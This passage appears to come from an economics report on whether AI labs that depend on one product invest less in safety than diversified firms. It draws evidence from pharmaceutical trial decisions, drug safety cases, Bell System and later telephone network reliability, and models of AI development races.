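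A lab that holds back one model can keep selling its earlier models and train another, so it is in a somewhat better position than a company that drops its only drug. The two cases are more alike when the bad news concerns everything the lab makes, such as a flaw in a training method that all its models share. Abandoning the method could then harm the lab's leaders as much as abandoning an only drug would harm a drug company's.

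### Experience, selection and pay

The early-stage companies differed from the mature ones in more than their number of drugs. They were smaller and less experienced, and they had been public for an average of 10 years, compared with 37. Any of these differences might explain their poor results.

Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira (2005), in *Productivity in pharmaceutical–biotechnology R&D*, studied about 1,900 compounds from more than 900 companies and found that experience seemed to matter a good deal in the later phases of clinical trials. A company that had taken one drug into Phase III had a 51% chance of completing the phase with its next one, compared with 81% for a company that had taken 30. The equivalent figures for Phase II were 69% and 81%. Experience hardly mattered in Phase I, where the trials are small and simple.

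Early-stage companies could fail more often because they have less practice at running trials, rather than because they are unwilling to drop weak drugs. Guedj and Scharfstein reply that inexperienced companies may look bad at running trials because they start trials of weaker drugs. Danzon and colleagues' own results are consistent with this reply, since the benefit of experience became statistically insignificant once they allowed each of the 22 largest companies its own underlying success rate. They also found that companies did better in Phase III when they concentrated on fewer types of disease.

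A company's drugs may fail in human trials because the drugs are weak or because the company has low standards for deciding which ones to test. Arora, Gambardella and colleagues (2009) tried to separate these causes in *A Breath of Fresh Air?*. They followed 3,311 American projects that began laboratory and animal testing between 1980 and 1994. They used a statistical model to estimate, for each type of company, how good its drugs were and how promising a drug had to be before the company would test it on people. To tell these apart, they assumed that commercial conditions, such as the size of the market, affect whether a company starts human trials but not whether the drug then succeeds.

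They estimated that established drug companies began human trials only if a drug had at least a 13% chance of eventual approval. The minimum was 11% for biotechnology companies founded before 1988 and 3% for younger ones. The younger companies also had much weaker drugs, so they took a smaller share of them into human trials (30%, compared with 57% at established companies) despite their lower standard. How often a company stops projects can therefore be a misleading measure of its standards, because a company that stops many may just have a lot of bad projects.

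The older biotechnology companies had standards similar to those of the established companies. Some of them, such as Genentech and Amgen, had by then acquired products to sell and wealth to lose. This supports the idea that a company becomes more selective as it depends less on one project, though the difference between older and younger biotechnology companies was only marginally significant. The younger companies may also have been risk-shifting, since they had little to lose from an expensive failure.

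Arora and colleagues also measured breadth directly and found that companies that researched a wider range of diseases set a higher standard, even among companies of the same type and size. This is better evidence about diversification than a comparison of young and old companies, but it still concerns breadth within one industry.

Another possible explanation for the cash-rich companies' behaviour is that some of their failures were sensible bets on novel drugs. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2021), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, measured novelty by chemical structure and found that companies develop more novel drugs after a financial windfall. These drugs are less likely to win approval, but their patents are more valuable. Guedj and Scharfstein controlled for novelty, but their measure would have missed a drug with an unusual structure that worked in a familiar way.

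The gap between small and large companies is also not always so wide. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 6.6% of small companies' drug candidates eventually win approval, compared with 8.5% of large companies'. Guedj and Scharfstein's figures were 6% and 15%. The newer estimates cover all diseases and use a much higher value as the cutoff between small and large companies, so many of the "small" companies have several drugs.

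Small companies can also stop trials too early. Conter and Ion, in *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, found that lack of funding caused 2.2% of trial terminations in 2000 and 7.8% in 2023. These terminations were more common when it was hard to sell shares. A single-product company's decision to stop may therefore depend more on the stock market than on the drug.

Having many products does not guarantee good decisions either, because much depends on who makes them and how the company pays those people. Da Rin and colleagues studied bonuses that reward research managers for moving drugs into the next phase. The share of companies in their sample that paid such bonuses rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. Where companies introduced them, managers advanced more of the company's own drugs, including less promising ones. Those drugs then succeeded less often in Phase II relative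 to drugs that the company had licensed from others. In Phase II, managers know much more than their bosses about a drug's prospects, and failure is so common that nobody is blamed for it.

This kind of bonus gives managers in large companies the private benefit that Guedj and Scharfstein described in small ones. A diversified company could create the same problem in its AI division by rewarding the division's leaders for launching models on time.

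Personal attachment can matter too. In *Excess Commitment in R&D*, Guenzel and Liu (2024) examined more than 10,000 trial projects and found that companies were less likely to drop a drug after an unexpected delay. A delay of one standard deviation lowered the chance of stopping by 4 percentage points, from an average of 31%. The delays did not seem to reflect better drugs, and the effect persisted when they looked only at delays caused by hospitals becoming busy with other trials.

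A lack of other drugs did not explain this behaviour. It was twice as strong when the same chief executive was in charge at the start and end of the trial, and it was also stronger when the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price. Companies with many products can evidently become attached to one of them, particularly when dropping it would mean the chief executive had to admit a mistake.

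### From failed drugs to harmed patients

Phase II trials mainly test whether a drug works. A cancer drug that doesn't shrink tumours wastes money and gives trial patients side effects without benefit, but the FDA will usually keep it off the market. Guedj and Scharfstein's results are therefore evidence about a company's willingness to stop a project, but not much evidence about how much it spends on safety. Willingness to stop may matter more for AI than for drugs, because AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model is ready. A developer that persuaded itself to continue could release a dangerous product without having to convince anyone else.

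Guenzel and Liu tested more directly for harm to patients by asking whether drugs that reached the market because companies were reluctant to drop them had more reported side effects. Each extra month of delay was associated with about 1% more reports, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The same reluctance also helped the public by bringing more treatments for rare diseases to market. A six-month delay raised the chance that such a drug would reach patients by 1.5 percentage points, from just over 10%.

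There is stronger evidence that hurrying the final checks is dangerous. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in several countries approve unusually many drugs just before informal deadlines such as the end of the month. December accounted for 18.64% of approvals, more than twice its share of the year. Drugs approved just before these deadlines later had more serious side effects, including more deaths. The regulators had no profits at stake, so the findings are not evidence about single-product firms. They do support the assumption that racing reduces safety, since the same agencies appear to have made worse decisions when they rushed.

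Large companies also rush after a setback. *Rushed Innovation* (Hermosilla, 2021) found that large drug companies bought the rights to more drugs from other companies in the year after one of their drugs failed in Phase III, although such deals usually take long planning. Hermosilla's summary for clinical researchers, *Negative Shocks May Hit Twice in Pharmaceutical Development* (ACRP, 2020), reports that these drugs were about 10% less likely to reach the market than drugs licensed in normal conditions. The companies may have checked the drugs less thoroughly or signed poor contracts. An article in Pharmaceutical Executive (2020) adds that companies tend to reward research leaders partly for having many drugs in development, which would encourage them to replace a failed drug quickly.

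Rushed licensing is weak evidence about safety because a drug that never reaches the market harms few people. But it shows that a company with many products can still hurry to fill a gap, much as Google did with Bard.

Recalls are more directly related to unsafe products. *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) examines whether competition between makers of equivalent drugs affects manufacturing quality. The data covered 939 recalls at 64 companies between 2002 and 2014 (Roddel, 2018, *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk*). A generic drug company must show that its product is equivalent to the original, but it has some freedom in how it makes the drug and trains its staff.

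More competition was associated with more recalls for serious faults, which could kill patients or do them temporary harm, and fewer recalls for minor faults such as labelling errors, where managers have more choice about whether to act. Ball and colleagues suggest that companies under pressure relax their quality standards and then overlook the problems they are free to ignore. The association may not be causal, because drugs with many generic versions may differ from others in ways that affect recalls. But the result fits Keeley's finding that banks took more risks when competition made their licences less valuable.

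These results are also a reason not to judge a company by how many problems it reports. A company that issues few recalls for minor faults might make excellent drugs, or it might be keeping quiet about the faults it finds. AI developers have similar freedom to decide whether to report many of the faults they find in their own models.

None of these studies of harm compares single-product companies with diversified ones. They suggest that deadlines and competition make products less safe, and both kinds of company face those pressures.

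### Buying a rival's drug to stop it

A company with existing products may stop a project for reasons unrelated to the project's quality. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) examines purchases by established drug companies of smaller ones whose drugs might compete with their own. The replacement effect gives the buyer less reason than the original owner to finish the new drug, even if the buyer paid a good price to keep the drug from taking its customers.

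One example is Questcor, which had a monopoly in the United States on a type of hormone drug that treats a severe form of epilepsy in infants. A synthetic competitor called Synacthen was in development for the American market. Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen in 2013 but did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, later accused Questcor of buying the rights to protect its monopoly.

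Cunningham and colleagues studied how common this is by tracking more than 16,000 drug projects before and after any change of owner. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug, on the market or in development, that treated the same type of condition in the same way. After a purchase, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to show continued development than projects bought by companies with no such drug. The two groups had been developed at similar rates before the purchase.

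The drop was concentrated where the buyer had most to protect, in markets with few competing drugs and where the buyer's own patent still had a long time to run. Only 22% of the smaller company's inventors ended up working for the buyer, and they became no more productive, which suggests that buyers were not mainly after its scientists. The result also held for companies with a single drug, so it did not arise because buyers kept the best of several projects. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of acquisitions in their sample, or about 46 to 63 a year, were made to stop a competing drug.

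A company is more likely to shelve what it buys if the purchase would replace something it already sells. A large drug company with no competing treatment was more likely to continue developing a drug it bought, however many other drugs it sold. A single-product AI lab can have as much reason as a diversified company to shelve a purchase that would replace its own product.

The overall effect of acquisitions on innovation is unclear, because the hope of selling to a large company encourages people to found small ones. Stopping a project can also be good for safety if the product is dangerous, but a buyer that wants to protect its profits would be equally willing to stop a safe one.

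### Three dangerous drugs

The OxyContin, Vioxx and Elevidys cases illustrate how companies that depended to different degrees on a single drug responded when evidence of harm emerged. These cases were chosen because they are well known, so they can't show how such companies usually behave.

Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller, in 1996. By 2001 the drug supplied about 90% of the company's prescription sales. The original FDA-approved label suggested that the slow release made abuse less likely. Federal prosecutors later concluded that Purdue had known of significant abuse in the first few years after the launch, according to a confidential memo that the *New York Times* revealed in 2018. Purdue's executives had testified that they learned of the problem in 2000.

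In 2001 Purdue agreed with the FDA to drop the claim from the label and add the agency's strongest type of warning, but it went on promoting the drug. A Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors and patients about the risk of addiction, and Purdue itself pleaded guilty to further federal crimes in 2020. In 2010 the company introduced a version that was harder to crush, but the patents on the original were then about three years from running out.

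Unlike the managers in Guedj and Scharfstein's model, Purdue's managers were not acting against the wishes of its owners. The Sackler family owned the company and sat on its board. The family took more than $10 billion out of Purdue between 2008 and 2017, part of it to pay taxes. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing claims far larger than it could pay. Money that had left the company was much harder for victims to reach, which weakened the threat of damages.

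Merck depended much less on Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis that went on sale in 1999. In 2003 Vioxx brought in about $2.5 billion, or 11% of Merck's sales. The first strong warning came in March 2000, when a trial of about 8,000 patients found several times as many heart attacks among those taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group.

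The FDA told Merck in September 2001 that its promotion of Vioxx played down the heart risk, and a stronger label followed in April 2002. In September 2004, a placebo-controlled trial found that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide within about a week, before the FDA asked it to.

Sarepta Therapeutics lies between the other two. Its gene therapy, Elevidys, made up about 46% of its product sales in 2024. Elevidys and Sarepta's other drugs on the market all treated Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Elevidys's label already warned of liver injury when Sarepta announced in March 2025 that a patient had died of liver failure. The company reported a second such death in June. Both patients had lost the ability to walk, and Sarepta stopped supplying the drug to other patients who could not walk.

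On 18 July, after news of another death in a trial of a related gene therapy, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused, arguing it had found no new danger to patients who could still walk. Three days later it agreed to a pause, saying it wanted to keep a productive relationship with the agency. The FDA let shipments resume on 28 July for patients who could walk, and in November it restricted the drug to those patients and added its strongest warning.

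The companies that depended more on their drugs were slower to give them up. Merck withdrew Vioxx before the regulator asked, Sarepta resisted the regulator's request for three days, and Purdue kept selling OxyContin. But patients could easily replace Vioxx with another painkiller, while boys with Duchenne had few alternatives to Sarepta's Elevidys. The FDA also soon accepted part of Sarepta's argument. Merck, for its part, had sold Vioxx for more than four years after the first warning. Having other products may have made Merck's final decision easier without making the company quick to look for evidence of harm.

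Diversification also did not keep Johnson & Johnson from marketing opioids. The company, whose other products ranged from baby powder to surgical equipment, later agreed to pay up to $5 billion to settle claims about its part in the opioid epidemic, while denying wrongdoing.

Merck's share price gives a rough idea of how much one dangerous product can damage a diversified company. The shares fell by 27% on the day Merck withdrew Vioxx, cutting about $27 billion from the company's value of around $100 billion. If Vioxx had made up 11% of that value, in line with its share of sales, losing the drug would explain $11 billion of the fall. The other $16 billion would be about 18% of the value of the rest of the company. In the earlier example of a parent company that could limit its AI losses, the parent matched a single-product lab's safety spending if an accident would destroy only 7.5% of the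 value of its other businesses.

That 18% is probably too high as an estimate of lasting damage. Investors feared enormous lawsuits, most of which Merck settled in 2007 for $4.85 billion. Investors may also have lost confidence in the company's ability to find new drugs. Merck's remaining products were much more similar to Vioxx than YouTube is to Gemini. Most were medicines that the same doctors prescribed to patients who had just heard that one of Merck's drugs could cause heart attacks.

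## Evidence from telephone networks

Until 1984, AT&T ran most of the American telephone system through the Bell System, a group that included local telephone companies, the main long-distance network, a manufacturer called Western Electric and a research laboratory, Bell Labs. Regulators limited Bell's prices and, for most of its history, kept competitors out. Few companies have had more secure profits, so Bell's record is useful evidence of how an incumbent behaves when its profits are secure. Bell built extremely reliable networks, but it also held back technology that threatened them.

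A legal settlement in 1956 confined Bell to telecommunications, so it was not a diversified company in the sense used here. Its history can show the effects of protected profits, but not of owning unrelated businesses. Alphabet's search profits give it some of the same security, though no regulator guarantees them.

### How Bell kept its switches running

AT&T expected each of its switches, the machines that connect one caller to another, to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years, an average of three minutes a year (Kuhn, 1997).

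*Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors* (Toy, 1978) explains how Bell Labs pursued this target in its electronic switches. Engineers installed two copies of every essential part. In the largest switches, both copies ran the same calculations in step and compared results every few millionths of a second. If the results differed, a program identified the faulty copy and kept the switch running on the other. The switch would then go down only if the second copy broke before someone repaired the first.

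If each copy fails λ times an hour on average, and a repair takes 1/μ hours, then:

average time before both copies are down = μ / (2λ²)

If one copy fails every 1,000 hours and a repair takes two hours, the pair would last 250,000 hours on average, or about 28 years. Halving the repair time would double that, so Bell worked hard to find faults quickly. At a trial exchange in Morris, Illinois, engineers deliberately introduced more than 50,000 faults and recorded the symptoms of each in a manual for repair staff.

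Bell began developing electronic switching in 1953, ran the Morris trial in 1959 and did not put its first large electronic switch into commercial service until 1965. Even then, Toy wrote, the new switches had many outages caused by flaws that only field experience could reveal.

The formula also assumes that the two copies fail independently. In Toy's field data, faulty processor hardware caused only 20% of the downtime. Failures to detect a fault or recover from it caused 35%, human error about 30% and software 15%. If two processors run the same faulty program, they make the same mistake, so comparing their outputs doesn't reveal it. An AI developer that used one copy of a model to check another would have a similar problem.

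### Who paid for the spare equipment

Bell's regulators used rate-of-return regulation, which let a company charge customers enough to cover its costs and earn a set percentage on what it had invested in its network. If the permitted return was 12% and the company could raise money at 10%, customers would cover the full cost of $100 million of backup equipment, including financing, and pay the company's owners an extra $2 million a year.

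Economists call the resulting temptation to overinvest the Averch-Johnson effect, and regulators call it gold-plating. In *Network Reliability and Regulatory Oversight*, Noam (1991) told Congress that the effect might explain some of the telephone network's spare capacity. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated long-distance service, did little to restrain overinvestment. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the commission had focused on setting rates of return and gave little attention to what the companies spent.

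The same rules gave companies much less reason to hire people. The California Public Utilities Commission later concluded that improvements requiring more labour had brought a company risk but no reward until the next price review. Between reviews, the company could keep whatever it saved by cutting labour expenses.

Secure profits did not guarantee good service, either. In *The Quality of Regulation in Regulating Quality*, Noam disputes that there was ever a golden age under Bell. Service in New York deteriorated badly in the late 1960s, largely because AT&T's headquarters had underestimated demand, though poor maintenance and a shortage of skilled staff contributed. In 1969 the *New York Times* called the service "miserable."

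New York State responded by increasing its telephone regulation staff from 25 to 95 and setting strict standards. Companies that missed them for three months in a row had to refund customers up to 20% of their bills, at the owners' expense. The companies predicted disaster, but they refunded only about $200,000 in 1972. They refunded nothing in the rest of the period that Noam covers, although the state tightened the standards twice. California had no general service standards for telephone companies until 1973. In 1980 it cut GTE California's permitted return on equity by half a percentage point until the company's service improved.

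Rate-of-return regulation made reliable equipment profitable, but fixing the failures that customers complained about took measurement and the threat of penalties. Frontier AI has no equivalent of rate-of-return regulation or of those measurements and penalties. A developer that spends another $1 billion on safety cannot add the cost to its prices unless customers think the model is worth more.

### Reliability after the break-up

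In 1984 AT&T gave up its 22 local telephone companies, which held about three quarters of its assets, to settle another antitrust case. The local companies became seven regional companies, according to American Heritage. AT&T kept its long-distance business, where it faced growing competition from MCI and Sprint. Regulators then began to replace rate-of-return regulation with price caps. A price cap limits what a company may charge but lets it keep any money it saves, so its owners pay for an unnecessary backup switch themselves.

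Many engineers expected competition to make telephone networks less reliable. Schneider, Bellovin and Inouye wrote in *Critical Infrastructures You Can Trust* that AT&T had been free to build spare capacity and alternative routes as a regulated monopoly, but competing companies could not afford to. Competitors also rented circuits from one another, so a company's backup might be unavailable when needed. Bellovin worked for AT&T, which had some interest in this view, but an expert committee had reached a similar one in 1989. In *Competition*, part of its National Academies report, the committee observed that disaster planners want to add spare equipment, while competition leads companies to trim costs.

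Technology was changing at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of competition. Fibre-optic cables carried far more calls than older lines, so companies needed fewer routes, and each break did more damage. When fire destroyed a telephone exchange at Hinsdale, Illinois, in May 1988, tens of thousands of homes and businesses lost service, some of them for weeks. The National Academies committee blamed the extent of the damage on concentrating equipment in single buildings.

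For nine hours in January 1990, almost half of the calls placed through AT&T's long-distance network failed, which cost the company more than $60 million, according to *All Circuits are Busy Now*. The fault was in software that AT&T had recently updated. One switch went down briefly, and the messages it sent as it recovered caused others to go down in turn. All the switches ran the same program, so the backups had the same flaw.

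Noam told Congress that competition had brought faster releases and shorter testing. A series of failures in 1991 fits his account and involved racing, in the sense used here, by a specialised supplier. DSC Communications, which made signalling equipment for the regional companies, changed a few lines of software and skipped its usual months of testing because the change was so small. The new version contained an error that helped to cut off millions of customers in several cities.

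The network as a whole remained reliable despite these failures. Kuhn analysed outages from April 1992 to March 1994, using the reports that companies had to file with the FCC when an outage affected more than 30,000 customers. He estimated that the network was available more than 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. He measured the damage in customer-minutes, the number of customers affected multiplied by the length of the outage.

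| Cause of outage | Share of outages | Share of customer-minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Too many calls for the equipment | 6% | 44% |
| Acts of nature | 11% | 18% |
| Mistakes by telephone company staff | 25% | 14% |
| Mistakes by others, mostly cutting cables | 24% | 14% |
| Hardware | 18% | 7% |
| Software | 15% | 2% |
| Vandalism | 1% | 1% |

Software caused little downtime, partly because about half of the code in a switch was for detecting and correcting errors. Overloads did the most damage, though the figure for them is too high because it counts everyone an overloaded exchange served, including people who were not making calls. Companies could have prevented most overloads by building larger networks, but Kuhn thought they had settled on a balance between reliability and cost that customers accepted.

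Kuhn had no matching records from before 1984, so his figures cannot show whether the break-up made the network more or less reliable. Noam compared the available measures between 1985 and 1988 and found that most stayed level or improved slightly. The share of exchanges and similar units that met the FCC's standard for dial tones rose from 97.6% to 98.8%. Work that depended on people did worse. New York Telephone missed 10% of its home service appointments before the break-up and about 15% afterwards, though this later improved somewhat.

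*Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (Ai, Martinez and Sappington, 2004) uses American data from 1991 to 2002 to study the change from rate-of-return regulation to price caps and to a related system in which companies shared extra profits with customers.

| Better under the new systems | Worse under the new systems |
|---|---|
| Time taken to install a new line | Share of installation appointments kept |
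| Number of faults customers reported | Time taken to repair a fault |
| Customer satisfaction | |

According to the simpler estimates in Ai and colleagues' *Technical Appendix*, at an average level of local competition, households under price caps got a new line 0.8 working days sooner but waited about two hours longer for a repair. These figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effects because they do not correct for the fact that states chose their own system of regulation.

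In the appendix's estimates, price caps were also associated with fewer unplanned switch failures, which is surprising if one expects a company to neglect reliability when its owners have to pay for it. Local competition had no clear association with switch failures. It was associated with much faster repairs under rate-of-return regulation, but this benefit almost disappeared under price caps.

In an earlier survey, Sappington (2003) also found mixed effects on service quality. Bell's protected profits were evidently not essential for reliable telephones. But by the time companies lost that protection, they had inherited Bell's equipment and engineering habits, and regulators were measuring their service more closely.

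### The network AT&T did not want

In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, designed a communications network that could survive a nuclear attack. AT&T's long-distance network depended on a hierarchy of large switching centres, and destroying a few of them could disable much of the network. Baran proposed a mesh of small, cheap switches, each connected to several others. The network would divide every message into short blocks and route each one separately, so that the blocks would go around any switches that had been destroyed. This idea, now called packet switching, is the basis of the internet.

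Baran tried for years to interest AT&T, whose lines the network would have used. He later recalled an executive telling him that the idea could not work, and that even if it did, AT&T would not help create a competitor to itself. The second reason closely resembles Arrow's replacement effect, but the account is Baran's own, and disappointment may have biased his memory. Many of AT&T's engineers sincerely thought the design impractical. AT&T was also not the only obstacle. The Air Force wanted to proceed without the company, but the Pentagon proposed giving the job to an agency that Baran considered incapable of it, so he advised waiting.

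The Defense Department's packet-switched network, the ARPANET, began operating in 1969 over lines leased from AT&T. A few years later, the official in charge offered to hand the network over to AT&T, which declined.

AT&T spent heavily on making its existing network reliable but turned down a design that seemed likely to survive damage better. This resembles the earlier example of a developer that passed up a safer AI design. An incumbent may spend most of its safety budget on improving its existing product.

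### Copper and fibre

There is better data on a more recent choice between an old network and a new one. From the 2000s, telephone companies had to decide whether to replace their copper lines with fibre, which carries much faster internet. In many countries, the owner of the copper lines had to rent them to competitors at a regulated price.

Bourreau, Cambini and Doğan (2012) modelled this choice in *Access Pricing, Competition, and Incentives to Migrate from "Old" to "New" Technology*. In their model, an incumbent owns a copper network that covers every area, and an entrant rents access to it. Each firm decides how far to build fibre, which costs more in some areas than in others. Profits from copper create a replacement effect for both firms.

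In a hypothetical area, the incumbent earns $6 million a year from its own copper customers and $4 million in rent from the entrant. With fibre, it would earn $12 million from its customers, but it would win many of them from the entrant, so the rent would fall to $1 million. Its total income would rise by only $3 million, from $10 million to $13 million. If it had never collected rent, it would have gained $6 million.

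Lowering the rent may not encourage fibre, because it makes copper service cheaper and customers will then pay less to switch. Suppose the regulator halves the rent, and competition cuts the incumbent's income from its own copper customers to $5 million.

| | Income with copper, $ million | Income with fibre, $ million | Gain from building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rent | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Half the rent, fibre customers worth 10 | 7 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
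| Half the rent, fibre customers worth 9 | 7 | 9.5 | 2.5 |

Bourreau and colleagues therefore found that the rent has an ambiguous effect on the incumbent. A low rent clearly gives the entrant less reason to lay its own fibre, because it can earn a good profit by renting copper. So the replacement effect can slow even a firm that does not own the old technology. A company that sells products built on another developer's AI model may be just as reluctant to see that model replaced.

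In *The Impact of Infrastructure and Service-Based Competition on the Deployment of Next Generation Access Networks*, Briglauer, Ecker and Gugler (2013) tested similar ideas by estimating how regulation and competition affected the spread of fibre-based networks. They used data for 2005 to 2011 from the 27 countries then in the European Union. Countries whose rules had done more to open the old network to competitors built less of the new fibre-based network.

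Moderate competition from companies with their own cable or mobile networks was associated with more fibre construction, and intense competition with less. One explanation is that an incumbent with a few rivals builds fibre to keep its customers, while one with many expects too little profit to pay for it. Countries also moved slowly towards the amount of fibre that conditions seemed to justify. The study compares whole countries in the early years of construction, when most had little fibre, so it cannot show how an individual incumbent weighed its copper profits against investing in fibre. But it suggests that incumbents replace their old networks fastest when competition is moderate.

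### What happened when the market opened

The 1956 settlement that confined Bell to telecommunications also required it to license its 7,820 existing patents without charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents that the settlement did not cover. An earlier version of the study estimated that citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17% over five years.

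The increase came mostly from young and small companies, and it occurred only outside telecommunications. Inside the industry, Bell's operating companies still bought nearly all their equipment from Western Electric. Anyone could now use Bell's patents to design a better switch, but the main customer would not buy it. Similarly, publishing AI safety methods may not be enough to get them adopted if the firms best placed to use them have their own reasons to keep their current products.

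The 1984 break-up did open that market. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that American inventors' telecommunications patents rose by about 19% afterwards, and that companies unconnected with Bell accounted for the increase. Patents measure invention rather than use, but the networks modernised too. AT&T had been replacing its older equipment gradually. In 1988, while Sprint was advertising the clarity of calls on its all-fibre network, AT&T wrote off $6.7 billion, mostly to retire old equipment sooner, and reported its first annual loss.

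The local companies still had little competition in the 1980s, and the form of regulation affected how much they modernised. *The Impact of State Incentive Regulation on the U.S. Telecommunications Industry* (Ai and Sappington, 2002) found more modernisation between 1986 and 1999 under price caps than under rate-of-return regulation. Rate-of-return regulation rewards investment, but a company also earned its return on old equipment for as long as the equipment stayed on its books, so it had little reason to replace it quickly. For the same reason, it could install plenty of backup switches and still be slow to adopt new ones.

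### Safety functions that customers rarely use

Telephone networks offered unusually favourable conditions for private investment in reliability. Customers notice at once when a call fails. Regulators could count failures, compare companies and cut their profits. For decades, regulated prices also covered the cost of prevention. Failures were common enough to learn from, with 303 large ones in the two years Kuhn studied.

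Businesses likewise notice when an AI model is unavailable or writes code that does not run, and they can switch to another developer. But customers can rarely check how thoroughly a developer has tested a model for dangerous abilities. Noam warned Congress that when buyers cannot verify reliability, sellers are tempted to offer lower quality at a lower price. Noam's warning applies better to most AI safety work than Bell's record does.

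Emergency calls are the part of a telephone service that most resembles this kind of safety. Most customers rarely make one, so they would not notice if the service failed. On 18 September 2025, the Australian company Optus upgraded a firewall and accidentally blocked emergency calls across South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales for about 14 hours. Ordinary calls still worked, so the company's usual monitoring raised no alarm. Several customers reported the problem to its call centre, but the staff did not pass on the warnings.

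Optus's board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, a former public official. She found that 455 emergency calls had failed and that Optus and its contractor had made several mistakes, including not diverting calls from the equipment before working on it. Officials linked at least two deaths to the outage.

Optus belongs to Singtel, a wealthy Singaporean group with telephone businesses across Asia as well as data centres and computer services. Most of those businesses use other names, so in the earlier notation B was large but f was probably small.

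Optus had also had a recent warning when a nationwide outage in November 2023 prevented 2,145 people from reaching the emergency services. It paid penalties of about A$12 million, roughly 0.15% of its annual revenue. In the same month as the 2025 outage, a court ordered Optus to pay A$100 million for pressuring vulnerable customers into buying phones and contracts they did not need, more than eight times what it had paid for the failed emergency calls in 2023.

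## Models of an AI race, extended to firms with other businesses

An AI disaster might destroy every developer's business, whichever of them caused it. By contrast, a failed drug hurts its maker and some patients, and a broken telephone exchange cuts off one company's customers. Several economists have modelled races in which a disaster hurts all the developers at once, unlike Tsoy's supply-chain model, in which a failure harms the businesses that use the AI.

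These models mostly describe identical firms that earn money only from AI, so they don't compare single-product labs with diversified companies. The comparisons below extend the models to firms with other businesses, using invented numbers, and are not findings from the original papers.

### Cutting safety to win

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) describe its model in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Each developer has a fixed capability and chooses how much safety to build in. Safety slows a developer down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The developer with the best performance wins the race and builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

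Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 above the follower's. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.7. A follower that would gain nothing from the leader's success will do this, and the leader has to cut its safety in response. The leader is secure only at a safety level of 0.2, where even a follower with no safety could only draw level, and the chance of disaster is then 80%.

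The follower has less reason to cut safety if it can live with the leader's success. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman measured this with a number they called enmity. At zero, a developer does not mind who wins. At one, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Let s be the leader's safety level, Δ its lead and e the follower's enmity. The follower gets (1 − e)s by letting the leader win and slightly less than s − Δ by overtaking it, so it holds back when:

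s ≤ Δ / e

Owning other businesses could lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests that firms may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster that threatens the wider economy. A diversified company has a more direct reason, because it may keep its older businesses if a rival builds safe AI. Let V be the value of its AI business if it wins and, as before, fB the loss that a disaster would cause to its other businesses. If a rival's safe success leaves those businesses untouched, then:

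e = V / (V + fB)

The table uses the earlier example of a company with an AI business worth $500 billion and other businesses worth $3 trillion. The leader is still 0.2 ahead.

| The follower | Enmity | Highest secure safety level for the leader | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure-play lab | 1 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Diversified, disaster destroys 10% of other businesses | 0.63 | 0.32 | 68% |
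| Diversified, disaster destroys 50% | 0.25 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Diversified, disaster destroys 50% and a rival's success destroys 30% | 0.70 | 0.29 | 71% |

The last row shows the pre-emption effect. A company that expects a rival's AI to ruin its search business has nearly as much reason to cut corners on safety as a lab with no other business.

In this model, how careful the leader can be depends on whether the follower has other businesses. A single-product lab could be fairly careful if its closest rival were a diversified company with little to lose by coming second. If a diversified company were leading with a single-product lab close behind, it would be under more pressure to take risks.

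Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that when developers are hostile enough, the race becomes more dangerous if they know each other's capabilities. Emery and colleagues show that this result depends on assuming that the slightest lead guarantees victory. If luck also matters, open information often makes the race safer, because developers that discover they are far apart compete less. They also find that races are more dangerous when the losers' AI can cause a disaster too, partly because each developer relies on the others' safety work.

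### More firms, and firms with more money

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

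When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win.

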